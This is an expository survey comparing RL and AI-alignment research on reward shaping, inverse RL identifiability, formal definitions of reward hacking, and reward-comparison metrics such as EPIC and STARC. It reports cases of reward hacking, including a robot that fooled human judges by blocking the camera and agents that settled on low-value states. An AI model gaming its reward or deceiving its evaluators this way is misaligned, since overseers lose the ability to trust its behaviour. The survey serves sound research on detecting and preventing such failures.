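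Most of the answer comes from shaping, an RL result that has clearly transferred here. There are two independent ways to assign scores to three states so that the average starting score is zero, and shaping with such scores leaves every policy's return unchanged. The returns therefore don't fully determine the reward, and the visit counts span at most four dimensions, not six. The counts always add up to the same total, which leaves three dimensions. A policy also has three free choices, one probability for each state, and the rest of the proof relies on this match.

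Osei uses the theorem in training. The simulated robot rarely finds dirt by chance, so Osei adds a shaping reward based on its distance from the next dirty cell or the bin, and cites the theorem as a guarantee that this cannot open a new gap between the proxy and the true objective. The guarantee is not quite complete. Osei's runs stop after 40 steps, and adding up the shaping rewards over a run leaves

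γ⁴⁰Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

where Φ is the score attached to a state. The first term depends on where the robot finishes, so it can slightly change which policy is best. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, γ⁴⁰ is about 0.13, so the effect is probably small. Marek Grześ examined this problem in a 2017 paper on shaping in tasks that end. Ibrahim and colleagues and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* both cite that paper, but Osei does not. Citing the famous theorem did not bring along the later work on its limits.

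The RL papers mostly cite the alignment markers to motivate their work. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* cites three of them together in its opening sentences, to support the claims that people find it hard to specify objectives and that hand-written rewards often go wrong. Its method draws much more on the work of Christiano and colleagues. Like theirs, it trains several reward models and collects preferences where the models' predictions disagree most.

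This difference partly reflects what each literature offered the other. Anyone can use a theorem in a proof, but a list of open problems is mainly useful for explaining why a subject matters. The formal definition of reward hacking is an exception, and one of the RL papers could have made more use of it. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its authors suggested that later work could measure degrees of hackability by counting the policies that the proxy puts in the wrong order.

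*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* does something very close to this. It takes pairs of behaviors that a person has ranked and compares how many a reward function orders the same way with how many it orders the opposite way. Although this method is what the two papers most have in common, it cites the definition paper only for the general point that reward design is difficult and error-prone. It presents its score as an extension of a test by Knox and James MacGlashan. The two lines of work may well have reached the idea independently.

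### Surveys from each side

A survey's reference list matters more than an ordinary paper's, because newcomers to a subject use it to find what to read. Ibrahim and colleagues searched several databases with combinations of terms such as "reward shaping", "reward engineering", "reward design" and "control systems". Their terms did not include "reward hacking", "specification gaming" or "alignment". They considered only studies from 1999 to 2024, which excluded the 1998 bicycle study, and kept the 55 that applied shaping to control problems and reported empirical results.

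These rules explain some of the gaps in the table. A blog post about known cases or a purely theoretical definition would not have qualified. But the bibliography has 76 entries, so the review could have included background reading, which its subject warranted. The review lists seven pitfalls without citations. They include reward hacking, "deceptive rewards" and "misaligned reward with true objective", which all describe much the same problem. The review cites *Concrete Problems* much later, in a section on moving robots from simulation to the real world, as the source of the cleaning-robot example. A reader would learn the term and one example but would not find the experiments or the formal definition.

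The review has more contact with alignment than this suggests. It takes its definitions of reward shaping and reward engineering from a 2014 paper by Daniel Dewey, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the 2015 statement of research priorities for beneficial AI with Russell. It cites Ng, Harada and Russell for the shaping formula. Dewey's paper is one of four works that the review exempted from its usual requirement of empirical results. Another of the four argues, partly on safety grounds, that a single number is not enough as a reward. The review also cites a 2017 paper on inverse reward design, which treats the reward a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants.

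On the alignment side, one broad survey from the same period has more than 690 references. They include the shaping theorem, Ng and Russell's IRL paper and a 2007 paper on a Bayesian form of IRL, but neither of the papers on optimal rewards. In a list that long, the inclusion of a classic theorem is weak evidence of how much the survey draws on shaping research, though an omission is slightly stronger evidence. Readers can find the other field's most famous work through either survey, but the RL review is of little help in finding more.

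### Credit for learning from comparisons

None of the six lists includes Akrour and colleagues' 2011 and 2012 papers. This is unremarkable for most of the six, but two analyze or use methods that learn a reward from choices between behaviors. Both credit Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper with the standard method.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* cites no work on learning rewards from preferences older than two 2017 papers, one by Christiano and colleagues and one on robotics by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. It also cites Christiano and colleagues for the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person is more likely to prefer the run with the higher total reward as the difference between the two runs grows. The citation accurately describes common practice in RLHF, but a reader could easily mistake the 2017 paper for the origin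 of the model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

Christiano and colleagues cited Akrour's papers, but the two later lists show credit shifting from Akrour to Christiano and colleagues. Once a paper becomes the usual reference for a method, authors can cite it alone and omit the work it built on. This can happen within a single community, since *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* is an RL paper and the work it omits is also from RL.

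The main language-model papers of 2019 to 2023 would be a more important test, because they introduced many more people to RLHF. Two papers about reward functions cannot show how the language-model papers divided the credit. The other four reference lists suggest that the 2017 paper isn't always cited either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites OpenAI's blog post about that research, but not the paper itself, for the example of a robot that fooled its human judges by placing its hand between the camera and an object. It also cites two of the language-model papers as evidence that learned rewards remain popular. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* relies on human preferences throughout without citing Christiano or Akrour, and names cooperative IRL as its example of early alignment research.

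*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* does the most to recover the older history, though it omits Akrour. It traces its problem to experiments on how people teach agents, beginning with work by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in 2006. It singles out a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, which found that people often use feedback to indicate how good an action is compared with the best one available, rather than to assign it an immediate reward. A learner that treats this feedback as reward can end up staying in states that are worth nothing. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the 2015 study anticipated its own argument about current reward-learning methods.

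## Theorems about equivalent rewards, proved in both literatures

Checking whether two groups proved the same thing requires comparing their results, not just their reference lists, and theorems are the easiest results to compare because their assumptions are explicit. RL and alignment researchers have both proved theorems about equivalent rewards, meaning rewards that a designer could swap without changing, for example, which policy is best. Almost all of these theorems trace back to potential-based shaping. The later papers usually cite the earlier ones and add something new. The two papers that come closest to duplicating each other are both RL papers from 2021, and economists already knew much of what they contain.

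### The shaping theorem

Shaping rewards can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which ones never do. Write F(s, a, s′) for the extra reward an agent gets when it takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The extra reward is potential-based if

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. According to the theorem, training on R + F leaves the agent with exactly the same optimal policies as training on the original reward R, in every environment.

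The proof takes only a few lines, which Klassen (2016) sets out in course slides on the paper. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return available to an agent that starts in s and takes action a. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

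Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, R + F. So Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task, which has only one solution. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains best. The values of every other policy shift in the same way, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

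Klassen illustrates the theorem with four states in a row, followed by a goal. Each step between the four states, forward or back, gives a reward of −1. The final step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To help the agent find the goal, a designer might add a bonus of 3 for each forward step between the four states. A forward step then gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so an agent that steps forward and back gains 1 per loop and can repeat this forever. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent had a reward with the same flaw.

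Suppose the designer instead gives the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. Each forward step between the states earns the same bonus of 3, but each step back now gets an extra penalty of 3. The loop's total reward is −2, as it was originally.

| Route from the first state | Original total | With the +3 bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
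| One loop, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With potentials, the values in between cancel out, so every route gains 9, the potential of the goal minus that of the first state. The ranking of the routes therefore cannot change.

The theorem holds for any potential, but some potentials help more than others. If each state's potential equals the highest return available from that state, the agent can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards. The agent has to learn these values, and a designer rarely knows them in advance but can often estimate them. For example, one of the 1999 experiments used a grid on which an attempted move toward the goal made about 0.8 steps of progress on average, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

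### In what sense the formula is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without knowing more about the task, a designer cannot be sure that an extra reward that is not potential-based will leave the best policies unchanged. Some such rewards do leave them unchanged. Suppose the step from the second state of the chain back to the first carries an extra penalty of 1. This penalty is not potential-based, because a potential-based reward would cancel out around the loop between the two states. The best policy is still to walk straight to the goal. But if each trip around that loop had originally earned 0.5, looping forever would have been best, and the penalty would have changed that.

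So the formula is necessary for a guarantee that covers every environment and every original reward, but not for leaving the best policy unchanged in one particular task. Ng and colleagues' version of the converse assumes that the agent might be able to jump from any state to any other, but designers can usually rule out some of these jumps. For example, someone working with a robot on a grid may not know where the walls are but knows that the robot cannot teleport.

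Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that even if the designer can rule out many transitions, potential-based rewards (with bounded potentials) are still the only extra rewards that are always safe. The proof requires that wherever two next states are possible, the environment can offer separate actions that lead to them.

They also give a way to recognize potential-based rewards. A potential-based reward has the same discounted total along all two-step routes with the same starting state and the same final state. The +3 bonus fails this check when γ is 0.9, because from the second state of the chain, going forward and then back earns a bonus of 3, while going back and then forward earns 2.7. A bounded reward that passes the check everywhere must be potential-based if any two steps out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later.

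*Calculus on MDPs* connects the two literatures. It cites Akrour and colleagues' early work on preferences alongside that of Christiano and colleagues, and calls the 1999 paper, whose theorem it extends, by far its most important predecessor. It also introduces a method for picking one representative from each set of equivalent rewards, which is also useful for measuring how far apart two rewards are.

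RL researchers had extended the theorem in other directions before that, and sometimes duplicated one another. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved a version for games with several players, and noted that while their paper was under review, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko had published similar work. Both teams were in RL and built on the same 1999 theorem, so duplication can happen within one community when two groups see the same next step.

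### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Many RL algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from each action in each state, and update it after every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One starts with some initial table and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s in that table. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts.

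To see why, suppose that in the chain the shaped learner's table starts at zero and the other learner's table starts at the potentials. Both learners step from the first state to the second.

- **Shaped learner:** It receives −1 + 3 = 2, and its estimates for both states are zero. The result is 2 better than it expected.
- **Unshaped learner:** It receives −1 but arrives in a state that it already values at 3. Its estimate for the first state was zero, so the result is again 2 better than it expected.

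Wiewiora proves by induction that the two corrections also match at every later step. In each state, the two tables differ by the same amount for every action, so the learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as nearly all common methods do.

This result explains why potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Shaping amounts to an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. The result also shows that shaping can affect learning speed, which the 1999 theorem leaves open, because starting values strongly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal. In deterministic environments, starting with overly high values keeps the time polynomial in the number of states and actions, while overly low values can make it exponential. A bad potential can therefore make the best policy much harder to learn.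 Wiewiora recommended setting the initial value table directly when the number of states is finite.

### Which rewards could explain the behavior?

The shaping theorem also limits IRL. Because shaping never changes the best policies, an observer who sees an agent follow a best policy cannot tell whether its reward was shaped.

Ng and Russell, who had also co-written the shaping paper, addressed the wider problem a year later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and found that having so many was a key difficulty. They proposed picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the basic observation that many rewards can explain the same policy to a 1998 paper by Russell and to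 Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's costs from its optimal behavior.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this problem from the alignment side in 2018, for agents that may be irrational. Suppose a person always takes the stairs. The person may like stairs and act rationally, dislike them and reliably choose badly, or have no preference and act out of habit. An observer cannot tell which from behavior alone, because the observer has to infer both the reward and how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that favoring simple explanations does not solve this, since some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one. Observing the person in more environments does not solve it either, which they used to distinguish their problem from the ambiguity already known in IRL. They shared the premise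 of Ng and Russell's paper and knew the IRL literature, but their theorem was new.

Cao and colleagues made the opposite assumption, that the observer knows exactly how the agent makes decisions. Their agent is entropy-regularized, meaning that it gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. It picks better actions more often but never rules out the others, so the probabilities show how strongly it prefers one action to another. If λ is the size of the bonus and π(a | s) the probability of action a in state s, the rewards consistent with the agent's behavior are exactly

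R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives a different reward, and v then turns out to be the value that an optimal agent gets from each state.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

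The last two terms of the formula are a shaping reward with potential −v, averaged over the next state. Cao and colleagues discuss the 1999 theorem but emphasize that it covers every environment and agents without the randomness bonus, while theirs covers one environment and agents with it. They add that, without the bonus, shaping does not account for all the rewards that produce a given optimal policy in one environment. For example, it does not account for the extra penalty in the chain.

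They then show that a second environment can usually settle the matter. Consider an agent that can be in state A or state B, and can stay or switch at each step. The discount factor is 0.9, λ is 1, and the agent chooses each option half the time. Two of the many possible explanations are:

| Reward | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Move to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
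| Toll and refund | 0 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Under the toll and refund, the agent loses 0.9 when it enters B and gains 1 when it leaves, which is worth 0.9 after one step of discounting. Staying in B gives just enough reward to make up for the delay. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either state, as with zero reward, and no amount of data from this environment could show which of the two rewards it has. But if the discount factor falls to 0.5, the discounted refund no longer covers the toll. An agent with zero reward still chooses at random, while one with the toll and refund chooses A as its next state 60% of the time.

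In general, two different discount factors or two sufficiently different environments identify the reward up to an added constant. Kareem Amin and colleagues had earlier shown that several well-chosen environments could identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant and a scale. Cao and colleagues cite this work and explain that the randomness of their agent's choices fixes the scale. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition on the environments in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if two nontrivial shaping rewards, one for each environment, would turn it into the same new reward.

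### Two results in one year, and several afterward

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) is a closely related analysis, published soon after Cao and colleagues released their first preprint. Its agents also get a bonus for randomness, but they have a deadline and act in deterministic environments. Kim and colleagues distinguish two levels of success, in which an observer learns either only which whole runs the agent prefers or the reward for each action in each state, up to a constant.

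In a deterministic environment with one starting state, behavior always reveals the preferences between runs. It also reveals the individual rewards if the possible runs are varied enough. Without discounting, the test is to count how often each run visits each state and action, and check whether these counts give enough independent equations to solve for the rewards. Kim and colleagues also give efficient algorithms for such tests.

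When an agent faces a deadline, its choices at the last step depend only on the rewards it can still get, while its earlier choices also depend on future rewards. Comparing the two helps separate immediate rewards from later ones, much as comparing choices under two discount factors does.

Kim and colleagues knew of no earlier work in the IRL literature formally studying identifiability. That is a strong claim, since Ng and Russell had characterized the set of possible rewards in 2000, though they gave no conditions for narrowing it to one. A revised version of Cao and colleagues' paper credits Kim and colleagues and extends their analysis to random environments and to known rewards at the deadline. The two papers overlap in their question and the type of agent they study, but the first version of each contained results the other lacked. They are the closest match among the pairs compared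 here, and both are RL papers.

Later papers prove Cao and colleagues' formula again in more general or more convenient forms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) derives the invariance, calls it the counterpart of classical reward shaping, and lists Cao and colleagues among those with related results. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the same characterization and then picks one reward from the set of equivalent rewards by least squares. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, crediting both Cao and colleagues and the 1999 theorem. Each paper repeats the proof as a step toward an estimation method, and at least two of the three acknowledge the earlier work, so the repetition is weak evidence that researchers were unaware of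 it.

### A catalog of ambiguities

Much of this work is about when an observer can find the true reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked when failing to find it matters. They treat a source of data, such as demonstrations or comparisons, as a function that takes in a reward and produces observations. If two rewards produce the same observations, no amount of that data can separate them. This ambiguity is harmless for an intended use if rewards that produce the same observations also lead to the same result in that use.

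In the example with states A and B, confusing the zero reward with the toll and refund doesn't affect predictions about the same agent in the same environment, but it would mislead someone predicting what the agent will do with a discount factor of 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues, who include Russell, cite almost all of the earlier work: the shaping theorem, Ng and Russell, Armstrong and Mindermann, Cao and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues. They present their framework as progress on an open problem from the 2018 reward-modeling program of Leike and colleagues. Their theorems on demonstrations extend earlier ones to more kinds of agent and more general rewards. They describe their analysis of comparisons between runs as the first formal account of what such data leave undetermined about the reward. This analysis is directly relevant to RLHF, and none of the earlier identifiability papers covered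 such comparisons.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a result about shaping a reward and multiplying it by a positive number. For runs that begin in a given state, this multiplies every return by that number and adds a constant, and no other kind of change to the reward does so. Expected-utility theory had the same pattern long before, since utilities are unique only up to a positive scale and a constant, and Ng and colleagues had already mentioned that the scaling part was familiar from that theory. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers agents whose discounting does not follow powers of γ, so their preferences can change over time. The right version of shaping then depends on whether the agent anticipates these changes.

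### The earlier version in econometrics

Economists had studied a nearly identical problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. They observe a series of decisions, such as when a bus garage replaces its engines, and try to infer the costs and benefits behind them. To account for influences they cannot observe, they add a random shock to each option's payoff. Under the usual assumption about these shocks, the probability of each choice follows the same formula as for Cao and colleagues' agent. A theorem about which payoffs could explain the choices in one model therefore also applies to the other.

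In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that choices cannot identify the payoffs unless the researcher already knows the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the payoffs of one reference option. In a stationary model with n states, fixing the reference payoffs means supplying n numbers, as many as Cao and colleagues' formula leaves free. Economists therefore had the central point almost 20 years before the RL papers of 2021, but they stated it as a need for extra assumptions rather than as a family of shaped rewards.

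The RL and alignment papers differ in how much of this econometric work they describe. Cao and colleagues point to economics in the 1970s, including Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of wages and labor demand. Kim and colleagues cite a 1994 survey by the economist John Rust for examples of decision-makers whom researchers had modeled, and they claim novelty only within the IRL literature. Skalse and colleagues, whose paper has the closest ties to alignment, give the best account. They write that researchers in dynamic discrete choice have studied identifiability extensively, cite several examples, and explain that their own setting is simpler because they assume a known environment.

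### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, also led by Joar Skalse, connects equivalent rewards with reward hacking. Its main theorem is that if a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, it must rank them exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

The argument is geometric. In a fixed environment, a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface in the space of these visit counts. If the proxy's surfaces are tilted relative to those of the true reward, some small change in the counts raises one return and lowers the other. This is impossible only if the surfaces coincide, in which case the two rewards rank policies the same way.

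This argument requires a set of policies in which some policy can be varied slightly in every direction. The paper shows that this is still possible when the agent is limited to near-optimal policies or to almost deterministic ones, but not when it is limited to a finite set. For any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but doesn't give the same ranking as the true reward.

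An example from the paper shows that whether a proxy is hackable can depend on which policies are on the list. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. The proxy gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom but ignores the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy score gains at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. Now suppose the robot can also choose at random. Always cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both measures. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 for the owner. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher, so it is now hackable.

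Two non-trivial rewards rank all policies identically only if one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The rewards that add the same constant to every policy's return form a space with one dimension for each state, and shaping rewards fill that space. So in a single environment, if one compares average rewards for each state and action, a non-trivial unhackable proxy must be a positive multiple of the true reward plus a shaping reward.

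This makes the theorem a relative of the 1999 converse, but the two make different demands.

| Result | Environment | What must stay the same | Changes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | Any, even if unknown | The best policies, whatever the original reward | Shaping, positive scaling |
| Cao and colleagues | One, known | The choices of an entropy-regularized agent | Shaping |
| *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* | One, known | The order of policies, though ties may appear or disappear | Shaping, positive scaling, or a trivial proxy |

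Although the proof of the last result uses shaping, none of the three follows directly from another, so they are not duplicates.

Whether the whole ranking needs to match is debatable. In the chain with an extra penalty of 1 for stepping back to the first state, the changed reward still gives the correct best policy, but it is a hackable proxy. A policy that averages five loops between the first and second states before reaching the goal earns 87 under the original reward and 82 under the changed one. A policy that averages six loops between the second and third states earns 85 under both. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite order, though both policies are poor. This difference would not matter if training reliably found the best policy.

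*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* defends its strict standard by arguing that training often stops short of the best policy and can change course suddenly. This is a reasonable argument for caution, although the paper notes that practitioners have usually managed to avoid reward hacking with some care. It recommends using learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting, then checking those policies before deployment.

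### Rewarding the means instead of the change

The unhackability theorem does not measure how much damage a hackable proxy can do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a case where even a small error leads to the worst possible result. An agent moves between three states:

- **Common state:** It pays 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε, and then reaches the instrumental goal.
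- **Instrumental goal:** It pays −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- **Terminal goal:** It pays a large amount M, and the agent then returns to the common state.

The aim is to maximize the average reward per step. Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. An agent that always moves on gets an average reward of about 0.97. Now suppose a proxy gives the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. The average proxy reward is about 1.03 for moving on and 5 for staying at the instrumental goal. Training therefore favors an agent that stays there, where the true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

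The paper calls this error conflation. A reward conflates means with ends if it is, up to scale and a constant, a mixture of the true reward and each state's value (how good the state's prospects are). If value's share of the mixture stays above a fixed positive minimum, however small, the worst policy scores highest under the mixture once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, a standard way of learning from people, can also produce such a reward. It assumes that people compare short clips of behavior by the reward within each clip, but people may also consider where a clip ends and what is likely to follow. If they do, and if they compare single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With the numbers above, the reward would be about 97 higher for the instrumental goal than for the common state,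 and about 99 higher for the terminal goal. The agent would have even less reason to leave the instrumental goal.

This value function is also the ideal potential for shaping. A reward built from it is very helpful if the agent receives the change in value when it moves, but can be disastrous if the agent receives the value of the state itself. Under potential-based shaping, the agent would earn no bonus for staying at the instrumental goal, because the potential would not change. The paper explicitly rejects the hope that learned values might act as harmless shaping. Ng and colleagues had already traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. The paper adds a way that people's judgments can produce such a reward and a proof of how sensitive the outcome can be.

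*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which the paper does not cite, would class this proxy as hackable but would not predict the size of the loss. The theorem on slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and the paper acknowledges that its definition of conflation is probably too narrow for real settings. According to the paper, similar trouble is likely wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a low-reward state on the way to them is easy to revisit. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to collect a key.

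A 2024 study by Knox and colleagues shows that a safe reward and a harmful one can differ only slightly. The study considers people whose judgments reflect an action's advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best action available. By the shaping theorem, using the advantage as the reward preserves the best policies, because the advantage is on average the original reward shaped with each state's value as the potential. But agents trained on a learned approximation of the advantage performed poorly in several tasks.

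## Methods for judging a reward function before training on it

Since shaping and scaling leave the best policies unchanged, a fair measure of the difference between two rewards should ignore both. In 2020, researchers with close ties to AI alignment published what they believed was the first such measure, so reward evaluation was never a topic for RL researchers alone. People closer to RL practice later proposed an alternative that uses a person's ranking of behaviors instead of a known true reward. Developers of language models have their own tests, the first of which uses almost the same calculation as this ranking-based measure.

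### Why training an agent is a poor test

The usual way to test a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. It is slow, and if the agent behaves badly, it can be unclear whether the reward function or the learning algorithm is at fault.

An agent can also behave well in testing when its reward function is wrong. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, while the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent optimizing the same reward will go to C, the person's last choice. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm succeeds may also overfit the reward to that algorithm.

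*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that simpler checks have problems too. Subtracting one reward from another is misleading because a reward and a thousand times that reward are numerically far apart but favor the same policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but favor opposite ones. Testing a learned reward on held-out data shows only whether it is accurate on similar data, and training tends to lead the agent into situations the data did not cover.

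### EPIC: remove shaping and scale, then compare

Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), has two steps. The first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters stand for random states and actions. The formula adds the discounted average reward for steps out of the new state, subtracts the average reward for steps out of the old state, and subtracts the discounted overall average. Raising a state's potential lowers the reward for every step out of it by the same amount. The average reward for those steps also falls by that amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change.

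The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a sample of steps, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if their standardized rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. The distance is based on correlation, which doesn't change when a reward is multiplied by a positive number, so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it.

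For example, a robot can be in a hall or at its charging dock, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. The original reward is 1 for every step that ends at the dock. The designer shapes it with a potential of 0 for the hall and 2 for the dock, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

| Step | Original | Shaped | Original, standardized | Shaped, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
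| Hall to dock | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dock to hall | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, the average reward is 1 for steps out of the hall, −1 for steps out of the dock, and 0 for all steps together. The standardized value of moving from hall to dock is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0, or 0.5. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0, whereas correlating them without standardizing them would give a distance of about 0.38.

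Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, meaning the true return lost by training on the wrong reward. The regret is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the sampled steps cover what the two optimal policies do. The bound is loose. With γ at 0.9, rewards of 1 or −1 and perfect coverage (K = 1), it comes to 160 times the distance. No two returns can differ by more than 20, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.125.

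In practice, the distance predicted results better than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues trained several reward models on synthetic data for a maze in which the agent must go around a wall. Two models had distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and agents trained on them did almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Two others, learned by a form of IRL, had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them did badly. The same pattern held after the researchers moved the wall.

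They also built a reward, called "Mirage", to defeat their own method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. With steps sampled from random behavior, its distance from the true reward was only 0.02, lower than that of any learned model, yet agents trained on it failed. Adding an expert's behavior to the sample raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixture reached the remote spot more often. But someone who didn't already know about the spot would have had no particular reason to add the expert's behavior.

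### What DARD and STARC changed

EPIC's random pairs of states include impossible steps, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues wanted to include them because they might become possible in a new environment. However, a learned reward model was not trained on such steps, so its scores for them may be arbitrary. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues therefore use a model of the environment to draw next states that are at least roughly possible. Their measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), still ignores differences due to shaping.

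The change mattered in a simulated robot-arm task. Agents trained on a reward model fitted to numerical labels had an average return of 82, about the same as with the true reward, while those trained on a model fitted to preferences averaged only 33. With steps sampled from random behavior, EPIC put the worse model closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ordered them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse model and 0.050 for the better one, but the gap was small given the large difference in performance. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly where neighboring steps all have similar rewards, as in many robot tasks with short time steps.

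Skalse and colleagues objected instead that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the reward, although the loss should be judged relative to the largest possible loss. If a reward contains huge numbers for steps that never happen, the bound may be in the thousands even when the returns of the best and worst policies differ by 1. DARD came with no bound, and it can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that are identical on every possible step.

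Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances built to fix this. One version works as follows:

1. Pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and calculate the value V of each state under it.
2. Replace the reward for each action with the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states.
3. Divide the result by its overall size.
4. Measure the distance between the two results.

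In the hall-and-dock example, the first two steps give the same four numbers as EPIC's standard form. The averaging also removes a difference that EPIC keeps. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 for those states give every policy the same expected return as rewards of 1 and 1.

STARC's guarantee covers any change of policy that the second reward approves of. Suppose policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under reward R₂. Then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses, under R₁, at most

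U × (best return − worst return) × distance

where both returns are measured under R₁ and U is a constant. There is also a matching lower bound. Some approved change must lose at least a fixed multiple of the same quantity, so a large distance always means that a bad outcome is possible. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. A distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, so STARC supplies a matter of degree where the definition of hackability gives a yes or no.

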